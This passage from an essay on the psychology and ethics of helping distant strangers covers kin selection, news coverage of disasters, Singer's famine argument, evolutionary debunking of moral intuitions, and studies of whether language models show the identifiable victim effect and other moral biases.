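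The results may not apply to people in general, however. Bekkers, who reviewed the preprint in June 2026, objects that the players were self-selected. They came through a website where many had already worked through dilemmas about whose life to save, and a news article had advertised the game as a way to make the most of one's generosity. Half of those who answered a follow-up survey were under 24. This also weakens the preprint's claim that its results hold across cultures, since young people who enjoy moral puzzles online may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours.

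Nearly all the choices were also hypothetical. Only the 18,820 decisions made in the first three weeks, about 0.7% of the total, could affect real money, through two rewards of $1,000. It costs nothing to be generous with imaginary money, so the measured weight given to strangers is probably too high. Bekkers recommends comparing the first three weeks with the rest, allowing for differences between early and late players. He also points out that players strongly preferred money for themselves to saving one stranger's life, even when they would never receive the money.

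His third criticism is that the game did not hold need constant. The people whom charities help are usually much worse off than the players or their relatives, and the scenarios did not specify how badly anyone needed the meal or the medicine. A player who gives a meal to a relative may not be hungry, which could explain why players favored relatives over themselves. Players may also have chosen six strangers over a relative partly because they imagined the strangers were starving. A clean test of kinship would offer the same medicine, for the same illness, to oneself, a cousin and a stranger.

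Even so, players in the game knew exactly who was a relative and who was not, and most would still favor a large enough group of strangers over one relative. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people care about strangers only when they mistake them for family.

### What people think of those who favour strangers

Reputation could explain gifts to distant strangers only if people at home think better of the giver, and that depends on whether the giver helped a stranger instead of a relative. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, found that people judged someone who helped a stranger as morally better and more trustworthy than someone who helped a relative. But when the person could help only one of the two, people thought worse of someone who helped the stranger than of someone who helped the relative.

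The two judgements are consistent if people regard helping relatives as an obligation, because meeting an obligation earns little praise but neglecting it earns blame. In further studies, McManus and colleagues found that people also condemned someone who neglected a relative more than someone who neglected a stranger. These are averages, though, and when later tests examined participants one at a time, the combined pattern consistently fit only a minority of them.

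Kyle Fiore Law, Dylan Campbell and Brendan Gaesser found a similar penalty in 2022, even when helping the stranger would do more good. Their participants considered it less acceptable to help a socially distant person instead of someone closer. They also expected the helper to have worse relationships, and they cooperated less with the helper. The penalty remained in the last study, where the socially close and socially distant person were equally far away, so physical distance does not explain it.

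Kin selection doesn't directly explain why observers should mind when someone helps a stranger instead of a relative, because the observers have no genetic stake in another person's family. They may instead be looking for reliable friends, since someone who abandons her brother for a stranger might abandon a friend too. If so, a donor in Leeds could gain some admiration for feeding people in Korem, but only if nobody thinks of the gift as money taken from her family. Almost any gift could have gone to a relative, but people seem to hold this against the donor only when they can compare the stranger with a particular relative in need.

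The belief that people owe less to strangers may be learned. *Does Distance Matter?* (2024) reports how 406 American adults and children aged five to nine answered questions about pairs of strangers who were physically or socially near or far from each other. The youngest children, aged about six, were more likely than older participants to say that strangers have a duty to help one another. If partiality were simply an inherited rule, we might expect it to be at least as strong in six-year-olds as in adults. But young children tend to say that people must do anything nice, so the result may reflect how they understand obligation rather than whom they care about.

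### Disasters that miss the news

Television coverage changes how much people see of a disaster but not how far away it is. Journalists cover the worst disasters most, and those would attract more aid anyway, so a simple correlation between coverage and aid is weak evidence that coverage increases aid. In 2007, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg addressed this problem by looking at what else was in the news during about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. American networks had less time for an earthquake during the Olympic Games than for one a month later, even though the Games don't affect how deadly an earthquake is. The researchers also measured how many minutes the day's top stories took up, which captures other events such as a sensational trial.

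The American government was less likely to send relief after disasters that happened during other big news stories. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. Need and distance were the same on average whether or not there was competing news, so coverage itself probably increased the chance of relief.

Officials made these decisions, however, and they presumably did not depend on the evening news to learn of disasters, since American embassies report them to Washington whether or not television does. The officials may have felt more pity after seeing faces on film, or they may have acted without any such emotional response because they expected voters to ask what the government was doing.

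Philip Brown and Jessica Minty's 2008 study of the Indian Ocean tsunami is closer to the case of Korem, because it concerns private gifts. They compared online donations to American relief agencies with each day's news. An extra minute of nightly television news coverage was associated with a rise in donations equal to 13.2% of the typical agency's daily average, and an extra 700-word story in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal with a rise of 18.2%. Brown and Minty allowed for the timing of the coverage and for tax deadlines, but they had no unrelated event like the Olympics to help separate cause from effect. Editors may have run more stories on days when public interest was already high.

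Newspaper coverage was evidently associated with larger gifts too, though its readers see a photograph at most. This counts against the view that donors need to see the victims. The two percentages can't show which medium works better, because a minute of film and 700 words aren't equal amounts of news. Either kind of coverage tells people that the disaster is still going on, reminds them that they meant to send something, and suggests that others are giving. Film may have an additional effect, as the response to Amin's pictures suggests, but the tsunami data do not isolate it.

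Students who walked past the refugees gave less than students who were equally near but saw nobody. Americans also gave more to people on the other side of the world on days with more news of them. Neither result is what we would expect if human kindness depended on seeing a victim nearby.

News coverage also favours some kinds of disaster over others. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that for every person killed by a volcano, around 40,000 had to die in a food shortage for American television to be equally likely to report the two. A volcano erupts on a particular day and makes good footage, while a famine can go on for two years before a camera crew arrives, as the one in Ethiopia did.

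## Whether the evolutionary origin of an intuition discredits it

Explaining a preference does not by itself show that it is mistaken. Television coverage helps explain why people favor victims of volcanoes over victims of famines, and hardly anyone would say that the coverage makes volcano victims more deserving of help. Kin selection explains at least as well why a mother would feed her own son before a stranger's, but many people would say that she may do so. Philosophers disagree about what more is needed to show that a preference is mistaken. Their dispute starts from an argument about famine that does not rely on evolution.

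### Singer's argument about famine

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal. Britain had given £14.75 million to help them, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries could not justify responding like this. His argument has three premises:

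1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering without a comparable sacrifice.

If the premises are true, people in rich countries ought to give, and it is wrong not to, rather than merely ungenerous.

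Taken literally, the second premise requires donors to keep giving until another pound would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved in Bengal. Singer thought this strong version correct, but he also offered a moderate one, on which we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This version might let donors stop well short of poverty, but it would still forbid them to buy new clothes just to look well dressed when the money could keep someone from starving. Singer later conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that the moderate version is too weak, because people who sincerely believe that fashion matters morally could use it to avoid giving much.

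The pond illustrates the moderate version. Anyone who accepts a duty to the drowning child but denies one to the refugees has to name a morally relevant difference between the cases, not just one that affects how people feel. Singer did not think distance was morally relevant. He granted that people could once judge their neighbours' needs better than those of strangers abroad, but said relief workers on the spot had removed that reason for helping neighbours first.

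Singer also denied that the presence of other possible helpers reduces anyone's duty. A bystander who sees others ignoring a drowning child is no less obliged to rescue the child, even if he feels less guilty about doing nothing. Singer considered a donor who reasons that she owes only £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough. She would be right if everybody else were giving £5, but they are not.

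Following the philosopher J. O. Urmson, Singer suggested that most people disagree with him because societies treat as duties whatever their members must do to live together, such as not killing or stealing, and no society needs its members to help outsiders. He added that this explains the usual line between duty and charity but does not justify it. He was right, but the explanation does not show that the line is in the wrong place either.

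### Cases for and against distance

Peter Unger took up Singer's challenge in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In his story of the driver with leather seats, which Greene later borrowed, cleaning the injured man's blood off the seats would cost over $5,000. The man stands to lose a leg rather than his life, and he hurt himself while trespassing. Responding to the charity letter would cost much less and could save children who have done nothing wrong. By most people's standards the children have the stronger claim to help, yet most people condemn the driver who refuses and not the person who ignores the letter.

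Unger then varied the distance. In one version the driver hears about the injured man by radio from miles away, and ignoring him still seems very wrong. In another, someone at a holiday bungalow in a poor country throws away a letter about children dying nearby, and this still seems fairly innocent. Unger concluded that people respond to how conspicuous a need is and also fall into "futility thinking", a sense that helping is pointless when so many others will remain in need. He thought that neither affects what anyone ought to do, and that we should therefore trust our reaction to the driver and not our reaction to the letter.

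Frances Kamm, who defends the moral importance of distance in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), constructed two cases meant to differ only in distance. In both, you are visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning. Only you can save one of them, by putting $500 into a machine that is certain to scoop the child out. In one case the children are in a pond beside you, and in the other they are in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the duty to help is stronger when the children are near. She also argues that a factor can matter in some settings and not in others. If so, Unger's examples cannot show that distance never matters.

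Kamm's point about method is a good one, but the case for distance then depends on whether other people share her reaction to the two ponds. When Nagel and Waldmann held the other factors constant, their participants saw no difference in obligation. Their responses matter because Kamm's evidence is itself an intuition, though popular opinion does not settle what is right. Even if she is right that distance weakens the duty to help, that duty may still be strong enough to outweigh a cost of $500.

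Greene suspects that philosophers like Kamm reach a verdict first and look for principles afterwards. He describes an experiment in which people chose among identical pairs of tights. They tended to prefer the ones on the right, then said they chose them for their superior knit or sheerness. Philosophers may well do something similar, but a person who looks for reasons after making up her mind can still find a good one.

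### Greene's argument from lack of practice

Greene's 2014 paper *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* offers a more general reason to distrust some intuitions. *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science* (Lott 2016) sets out the argument before criticising it. Greene argues that automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them. That experience can come from our biological ancestors, as with the fear of snakes, from earlier members of our culture, as with the fear of guns, or from our own lives, as when a child learns to avoid a hot stove. Greene calls a problem *unfamiliar* if we have inadequate experience of it from all three sources. He says it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our gut reactions to unfamiliar problems to be reliable, so we should rely on them less and on conscious reasoning more.

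Greene gives two rough signs that a problem is unfamiliar. One is that it arises from recent cultural developments, and the other is that people disagree about it even when they agree on the facts. Global poverty seems to show both. For nearly all of human history, nobody could save a child on another continent, and people who agree about what a donation would achieve still disagree about whether they have to make it.

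If the envelope case is unfamiliar, the lack of an emotional alarm is no evidence that we may throw the letter away. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a gas leak doesn't show that the air is safe, because nobody built it to detect gas. In terms of probability,

new odds of a duty = old odds × P(no alarm if there is a duty) / P(no alarm if there is no duty)

If our ancestry and upbringing would have left us feeling no alarm at distant suffering whether or not we had a duty to relieve it, then the lack of alarm is equally probable either way and doesn't change the odds that we have the duty. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of such a duty before consulting her feelings should still think so afterwards.

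Discrediting the intuition that we may ignore distant children removes one reason for believing it, but doesn't show that we must help them. To reach that conclusion, Greene also weighs costs and benefits, which favours helping a distant child only if her life matters enough compared with the donor's shoes. That is a moral premise much like Singer's, and more experience with dangers or charity appeals would not establish it.

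### What counts as an unfamiliar problem

Dale (2020) argues in *Neurons and normativity* that nobody can say which problems are unfamiliar. Greene's example is driving a car for the first time, but a new driver has inherited the ability to track moving objects and has spent years riding in cars and playing with toy ones. If a culture can teach people to fear guns, it can presumably teach them something about cars. Even with an ancient problem like disease, no two decisions are exactly alike. Every problem is therefore partly old and partly new, and Greene doesn't say how much of a problem must be new for it to count as unfamiliar.

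Dale thinks a brain scan could not settle the matter by showing how much conscious reasoning a problem requires. This is because he finds that only one of the six regions Greene assigns to the emotional system has purely emotional functions, and Greene also assigns that region to the reasoning system.

People also differ in how much experience they have with a problem. A climate scientist's daughter may have thought about climate change all her life, while her friend has barely considered it. Greene could let each person judge how familiar she is with a problem, but people are poor judges of how their own minds work.

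The most promising definition Dale considers comes from *Moral Tribes*, where Greene distinguishes conflicts between "me" and "us" from conflicts between "us" and "them". Selection may have equipped people to cooperate within a group but not between groups, which would make the needs of distant strangers unfamiliar. Dale replies that cultures have since developed their own ways of thinking about outsiders, and that Greene's own definition counts what people learn from their culture as experience. Some of this experience may be very old, since Fehr and Henrich describe foragers who had elaborate rituals for receiving strangers.

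Dale goes too far in concluding that we should abandon the concept. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but some people are clearly tall. His objection is stronger against the claim that the envelope is a clear case, since many people in rich countries have received charity appeals all their adult lives.

Greene could answer that people can see a problem often without learning from their mistakes about it. In the model-free learning described earlier, the stored value of an action moves towards the reward or punishment that follows it. People who throw a letter away experience neither and never find out what happened to the child, so the stored value of throwing it away stays near zero. If a problem counts as unfamiliar when people get no feedback on their errors, the envelope is unfamiliar however many letters have arrived.

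However, feedback has to measure the right thing. A burn is a good sign that touching the stove was a mistake, but a scolding shows only that an adult disapproved. Dale notes that Greene never explains what makes a moral response reliable. If a reliable response is one that keeps children alive, then experience at ponds may have made our alarm reliable, and our lack of alarm at the envelope is a failure. That lack of alarm is not a failure if a reliable response is one that keeps the neighbours friendly. We need some view of what is right before we can call either response an error.

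### Whether brain science adds anything

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) had raised a similar objection to earlier papers by Greene and Singer, who used the trolley experiments to argue for trusting consequentialist intuitions over deontological ones. Berker argues against several ways of getting from the experiments to that conclusion. Coming from emotion does not make a judgement wrong, because emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters. Nor can we assume that emotional judgements are unreliable shortcuts to the moral truth unless we already know what that truth is. The claim that deontological intuitions evolved for an environment that no longer exists does not favour consequentialist intuitions either, because they are also products of evolution.

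Berker thinks the best argument available to Greene and Singer is that deontological intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors, such as whether a harm is "up close and personal". A version for the pond would go like this:

- People feel a stronger duty to help when the victim is near.
- Whether the victim is near is morally irrelevant.
- So we should not trust the difference in how people feel.

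This argument contains no claims about the brain, emotion or natural selection. Its second premise is a moral claim, which Singer had already made in 1972 without evidence from brain scans.

The first premise is a psychological claim, and the controlled experiments on distance count against it. If people respond instead to being the only possible helper, or to being a guest in a stricken country, the argument works only if these factors are irrelevant too, which is less obvious. Berker makes the same point about trolleys. Once we know what distinguishes the cases in which people object to a killing, we may decide that the difference matters after all.

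Even if two cases do not differ in any way that matters, an inconsistency between our judgements about them does not show which judgement is wrong. Dale reports that Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell made this point about trolley cases. People may be too reluctant to push the man off the footbridge, or too willing to divert the trolley. Similarly, someone could make her views about the pond and the envelope consistent by deciding that she may ignore both children. Hardly anyone does, because people are far more confident about the pond than about the envelope. So the comparison is persuasive largely because of an intuition about the pond, which on Greene's account is an automatic emotional response.

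Greene's argument from lack of practice partly escapes Berker's criticism because it needs to answer a psychological question, namely which judgements come from automatic responses. Evidence that people's answers change when they are distracted would serve as well as evidence from brain scans, but distraction experiments have had mixed results.

Lott denies that the origin of an intuition matters at all. He discusses Greene's example of a brother and sister who grow up apart, fall in love as adults and take precautions against having children. Greene argues that if our urge to condemn them evolved to prevent birth defects, and we have no other reason to condemn them, we should not do so. Lott answers that if we have good reasons to condemn the couple, the evolutionary explanation doesn't weaken those reasons, and if we have none, that is already enough reason to stop.

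This works for people who can give reasons. But many people, when asked why they may throw away a charity letter, can say only that it doesn't seem wrong. That impression is their only evidence, so they should be less confident if they learn that they would have had it whether or not throwing the letter away was wrong. Likewise, a jury should give less weight to a witness after learning that he was facing the other way, even though this doesn't show whether the defendant is guilty.

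### The symmetry problem

A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. Guy Kahane gave such arguments a standard form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). One premise states what caused the belief, and another states that this cause does not track the truth. If both premises are true and the person has no other grounds for the belief, the belief is unjustified.

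The causal premise is already uncertain for most moral intuitions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, researchers have moved towards accounts in which culture greatly modifies a shared biological core. Suppose, however, that selection did shape our intuitions about helping. It could explain many more of them than our readiness to throw away the envelope:

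| Intuition | How selection might explain it |
|---|---|
| We may ignore a letter about distant children | Ancestors lost no descendants by ignoring strangers they never saw |
| A mother should save her own child first | Genes for helping one's children spread through those children |
| We must save the child in the pond | Most children within reach belonged to relatives or neighbours |
| Pain is bad | Animals that disliked injury survived longer |
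| Everyone's suffering counts equally | No direct explanation, though habits of sympathy or fairness within a group may have spread to outsiders |

If an evolutionary origin discredits indifference to distant children, it should also discredit the conviction that we must save the nearby one. It should also discredit the compassion that people in Leeds felt for people at Korem. On the misfiring claim, they felt it because faces and tears had once signalled relatives and partners. That is no more connected to moral truth than the lack of such cues in a charity letter. We need some further reason to keep the compassion and reject the indifference, because the evolutionary story applies to both.

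Greene acknowledges that our concern for others evolved. In Giving What We Can's *Podcast interview #4* (2021), he advises us to "climb that evolutionary ladder but then kick it away", so that everyone gets the regard our ancestors kept for their own tribe. That ideal is attractive, but someone who prefers to stay with the tribe can ask why we should extend that regard to everyone instead of stopping sooner.

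In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street developed the problem into an argument against *realism*, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values. She thinks selection encouraged certain judgements, such as that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers. Realists can say that selection had no connection with the moral facts, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct. Or they can say that our ancestors survived better because they recognised the moral facts. Street considers this poor science because there is a simpler explanation, that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whatever the moral facts were.

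She concludes that we should give up realism, not our values. If what a person ought to do depends on what she would value after careful reflection, neither her concern for strangers nor her indifference to them is discredited by its origin. That person would have to ask whether ignoring the envelope fits with everything else she cares about. Someone who did not care about strangers, even after reflection, might not be making a mistake.

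Some realists, including David Enoch, reply that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured values that promoted survival, so those values would tend to be roughly right even if nobody had detected a moral fact. Critics object that this assumes a moral truth in order to explain how we know moral truths. The reply also does not help Singer much, because parents' devotion to their own children promotes survival as well as anything does.

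Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to break the symmetry in their 2012 paper, *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*. They defend the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that each of us should regard the good of any other individual as much as our own. They propose trusting a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and it cannot plausibly be explained as the product of a process that does not track the truth. They argue that partiality to oneself and one's family fails the last test, while universal benevolence passes because selection would have worked against caring equally about everyone. In their view, people recognise the truth of universal benevolence by reasoning, much as they do advanced mathematics. The ability to reason spread because it was useful, but it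 also lets people discover truths that never helped anyone to survive.

The principle of impartiality may not pass as easily as de Lazari-Radek and Singer think. If Enke and Schulz are right about the effects of weak extended families, belief in impartiality also has a cause unrelated to its truth, at least in some places. Kahane's team also found that people who feel more sympathy tend to agree more with impartial principles, so feeling as well as reason may lead people to accept the principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that pity for somebody on a screen concerns one person, while their principle also covers people nobody has seen. A misfiring cue could explain the pity without explaining why anyone would accept the principle.

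Kahane raised a more serious difficulty in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). To act on universal benevolence, we need to know what is good or bad for people, most obviously that suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a plainer evolutionary explanation. If such an explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, leaving impartial people with nothing to prevent. If we can defend that belief in some other way, such as by careful reflection, defenders of partiality can try to do the same.

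The natural reply is that anyone who has had a toothache knows directly that pain is bad, without relying on an inherited belief. This is plausible for one's own pain. A father might say he knows just as directly that his daughter matters to him, but it takes more argument to show that she should matter more to him than other children. So there may be an asymmetry between suffering and partiality, but it comes from what experience can reveal, and the evolutionary explanation is much the same for both.

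### The case for partiality

Defenders of partiality do not usually argue from the strength of parental feeling. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If he saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams said, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that he would save her without needing to consult an impartial principle first.

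Samuel Scheffler argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in seeing it as a source of reasons. A woman who says she values a friendship, but never thinks her friend's needs give her any special reason to help, does not really value it. Niko Kolodny similarly thinks that a man's reason for loving his friend is the relationship itself, including their history together. If his reason were her wit and kindness, he would have reason to replace her with anybody wittier and kinder.

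On these views, special reasons depend on relationships, which don't always follow genetic ties. An adoptive father has the same kind of reason to put his daughter first as any other father who has brought up a child. Someone who believes this may have evolved to find it plausible, but she can also explain what makes the relationship valuable without mentioning genes. Critics can ask why they should accept her explanation, just as they can ask why suffering is bad. But the history of natural selection gives them no better grounds for rejecting her explanation than for rejecting the claim that suffering is bad.

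Utilitarians can accept much partial behaviour, for different reasons. Singer allows that things may normally go better if we each take primary responsibility for our own lives, but he treats this as a rule of convenience that the extreme evil of starvation overrides. Freiman, in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, argues that even people who accept utilitarianism as the correct moral standard have some reason to follow their intuitions in personal conduct. A father who loves his daughter without calculating may do more good than one who calculates. Williams would say that both philosophers give the father the wrong reason for loving her.

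None of this separates the pond from the envelope, where both children are strangers, and a person's special relation to herself doesn't separate them either. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler proposed that people may give extra weight to their own interests, up to some limit. In a simple version, a person may refuse to help if

M × cost to her > benefit to others

where M is the extra weight. Suppose losing the shoes costs her 1 unit of well-being and dying costs the child 10,000. Even if M is 1,000, the weighted cost of the shoes is only 1,000, so she must help at the pond and answer the letter too.

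Weighting her own interests matters more when the letters keep coming. Each gift leaves her with less, so the next one is a greater loss to her. Once another gift would mean a loss of more than 10 units, the weighted loss exceeds 10,000 and she may stop. With M equal to 1, as Singer's strong version implies, she may stop only when a gift would be as great a loss to her as death is to the child.

The usual pond case involves one rescue, so it can't show how much people owe over a lifetime. Travis Timmerman (2015) imagined a woman who keeps coming across drowning children, each of whom will cost her about $200 to save. If she always stops to help, she will never have money or time for anything else. Timmerman thinks she may, at least once in her life, leave a child to drown and go to the theatre. If he is right, people can accept a duty to save the child in the pond without accepting the strong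 version of Singer's principle, though his case does not excuse someone who never responds to a charity's appeals.

### Conclusions that need no evolutionary premise

This reasoning about how much to give does not depend on life in ancestral groups. By the moderate version of Singer's argument, people who admit that they spend money on things of no moral importance, and that a charity could use it to prevent something very bad, ought to give some of it. They can dispute the facts about aid or the principle itself, but they can't avoid the conclusion by pointing out that their indifference is natural. Arithmetic alone also shows that a donor who wants her gift to save as many lives as possible, but sends part of it to a charity that saves fewer per pound, is making a mistake by her own standard.

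Parents can justify putting their own children first without appealing to evolution, and critics cannot refute them by pointing out that the preference evolved. Whether relationships give people special reasons to favor one another, and how strong those reasons are, depends on what relationships are worth.

The cause of an intuition matters mainly when people have nothing else to go on, as with the bare feeling that throwing the letter away is fine. Even then, the cause need not be natural selection, since upbringing could also leave people untroubled whether or not they were doing wrong. So even if the missing-cue claim were false, people would still have little reason to trust the feeling as long as they never learn what happened to the child.

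## Whether language models share the human pattern

Everyone has both ancestors and an upbringing, so it is hard to tell which produced a given moral feeling. Language models have no ancestors, no relatives and no neighbours who might return a favour. If a model offers more money for one hungry child than for millions, kin selection and reciprocity can have influenced that answer only through the people who wrote the text it learned from, rated its replies or worded the question. Such an answer cannot show whether the human habit is inherited, because a model can copy an inherited habit as easily as a learned one.

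### Three routes into a model

In the first of two main training stages, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes novels, charity appeals and newspaper stories about children stuck in wells. If writers dwell on single victims and give large numbers of victims only a sentence, a model that predicts their words well will tend to do the same. *Assert, don't describe*, a 2026 study of two small models, gives some evidence that text can have this sort of influence. It reports that linguistic features of documents used in further training shifted the models' reasoning about animal welfare.

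In the next stage, *preference training*, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. Raters may like a warm reply about a suffering child better than a cool one, so this training could strengthen the pattern without anyone intending it.

The wording of a request can also produce the pattern. A model asked to answer like an ordinary person may imitate what it has learned about people, and the same model may answer differently when asked for the best use of $5.

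If the pattern comes from the training text, it should be present before preference training. If it comes from raters, it should grow during preference training. If it comes from the wording of the request, it should appear or disappear as that wording changes.

Language models reproduce some human patterns of moral judgment but not others, so researchers have to test each bias separately. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared many models with a representative human sample on a survey about concerns such as fairness and loyalty. The models' answers differed from people's, and more capable models differed more. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rated a person's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if the person was a victim, generally at least as large an increase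 as people showed. But none of the models reproduced the human tendency to think less of victims who had given prior consent.

### Rokia and sixteen models

The most direct test of the identifiable victim effect in language models is *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a single-author preprint that reports ten experiments on sixteen models from nine organisations, with 51,955 usable answers. In the basic experiment, Raiyan told the model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. The prompt then described either one child, such as Rokia, or food shortages affecting millions, in wording adapted from Small and colleagues' experiment. No money changed hands, so each donation was only a number in the model's output.

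The average gift was $4.06 for an identified child and $3.79 for the statistical victims (d = 0.22). The models differed widely:

| Model | Identified child | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, after preference training | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, before preference training | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
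| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The *d* for a single model is easy to misread because it compares the gap between two appeals with the variation, sometimes tiny, in that model's answers to much the same question. In a study of people, *d* compares the gap with differences between individuals. Claude's −0.30 represents a gap of five cents, while Grok's 0.40 represents forty.

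The scores at both ends of the range are also unstable. Raiyan used two settings of *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. With almost no randomness, GPT-5.2 gave more to the identified child (d = 0.44), but with more randomness it gave a dollar less (d = −1.57). The same change raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from −0.39 to 2.64. Kimi's score is based on only 35 answers.

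Raiyan describes the pooled effect as about twice the human one, which Lee and Feeley put at an average of 0.10 for single victims. But an appendix splits all 3,726 answers in the basic experiment by temperature, and gives a *d* of 0.24 for 876 of them and 0.10 for the other 2,850. Weighted by number of answers, these average about 0.13, close to Lee and Feeley's figure. The pooled effect may be larger partly because it gives each model equal weight.

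The human figure is doubtful, since Maier and colleagues' correction for selective publication reduced it almost to zero. A model that favours Rokia may therefore match the result of the 2007 experiment more closely than it matches how people generally behave. It could have learned about that experiment from text, since about 94% of the models' answers correctly defined the identifiable victim effect when Raiyan asked about it. In nine of the ten experiments, the model was also told that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would", which it could do by repeating a famous result.

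The two appeals were no better matched than the originals. Only Rokia's explained what the money would do, one of the faults Hart and colleagues found in the 2007 study. Another experiment was a fairer comparison because every version concerned children who needed medical treatment. Adding names and personal stories raised the average gift from $3.33 to $3.59 for one child, and from $3.13 to $3.59 for eight. So the models did not show the singularity effect, in which identification raises gifts to one victim but not to a group. But the fuller descriptions also said that the children were badly underweight.

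Raiyan added details about a child one at a time. Adding her age raised gifts by 38 cents, but then adding her sex, name and home town lowered them. Gifts recovered only with a full story about her life and illness. The models seem to have responded to an account of somebody's need, and only a little to a name alone.

### Whether preference training strengthens the effect

Raiyan argues, largely from one matched pair of models, that preference training amplifies the effect. Meta released Llama 3 70B in versions from before and after this training, and *d* is 0.47 for the earlier version and 1.38 for the later one. But the gap in dollars grew only from 86 cents to 99. Most of the rise in *d* comes from the later version's much more uniform answers. If anything, the pair supports the view that models pick up the effect from text, because the model already favoured the identified child before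 raters had any influence (though the 86 cents rests on about 80 answers).

The results from the smaller Llama 3 model are inconclusive because it gave $5 every time after training and produced few usable answers before training. Raiyan also acknowledges that such before-and-after pairs differ in more than preference training.

The preprint also claims that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reverse the effect. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1 fit this claim, at least on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a leading reasoning model at the time, gave the identified child 87 cents more. Raiyan tested the sixteen models in March and April 2026, and newer ones have since succeeded them, so even accurate findings about these sixteen might not apply to the models people use now.

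There is better evidence that chatbot training can introduce a bias, but it concerns harm rather than charity. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more likely than people to favour doing nothing when a harmful act would bring about a greater good, a tendency called *omission bias*. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the question. Cheung and colleagues traced these tendencies to chatbot training by comparing models with and without it.

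Whether the omission bias is a fault depends on one's moral theory, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that some human biases work well, so anyone who removes biases from a model has to choose which to keep. The bias towards "no" can't be defended this way, because rewording a question can't change whether the same action is right. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people showed no bias towards "no".

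Raiyan's models gave away most of their $5, although a bias towards inaction might suggest that models would give little to charity. A model's answers to questions about harm may therefore predict its giving as poorly as people's answers to trolley problems predict theirs.

### Reasoning about the gift

Small and colleagues found that deliberation reduced people's gifts to Rokia and did not increase their gifts to the statistical victims. Raiyan looked for the same result in language models by telling them to reason before answering.

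| Instruction | Identified child | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the gift's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap between gifts to a single child and gifts to statistical victims. Utilitarian reasoning closed it, mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents rather than by reducing gifts to the child.

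Raiyan suggests that when a model writes step by step, each sympathetic sentence makes the next more likely, but has not checked this against the text the models wrote. A simpler explanation is that the appeals were mismatched. The step-by-step instruction also told models to consider how many people could be helped and the most effective use of the money. Only the appeal for one child described what a gift would accomplish, so a model looking for impact would find evidence of it only in that appeal.

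More reasoning does not always make models more generous. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning made models less cooperative in economic games. Each player in those games has a payoff to protect, so a model that calculates carefully has a reason to keep its money. Raiyan's step-by-step instruction instead directed attention to the effects of a gift.

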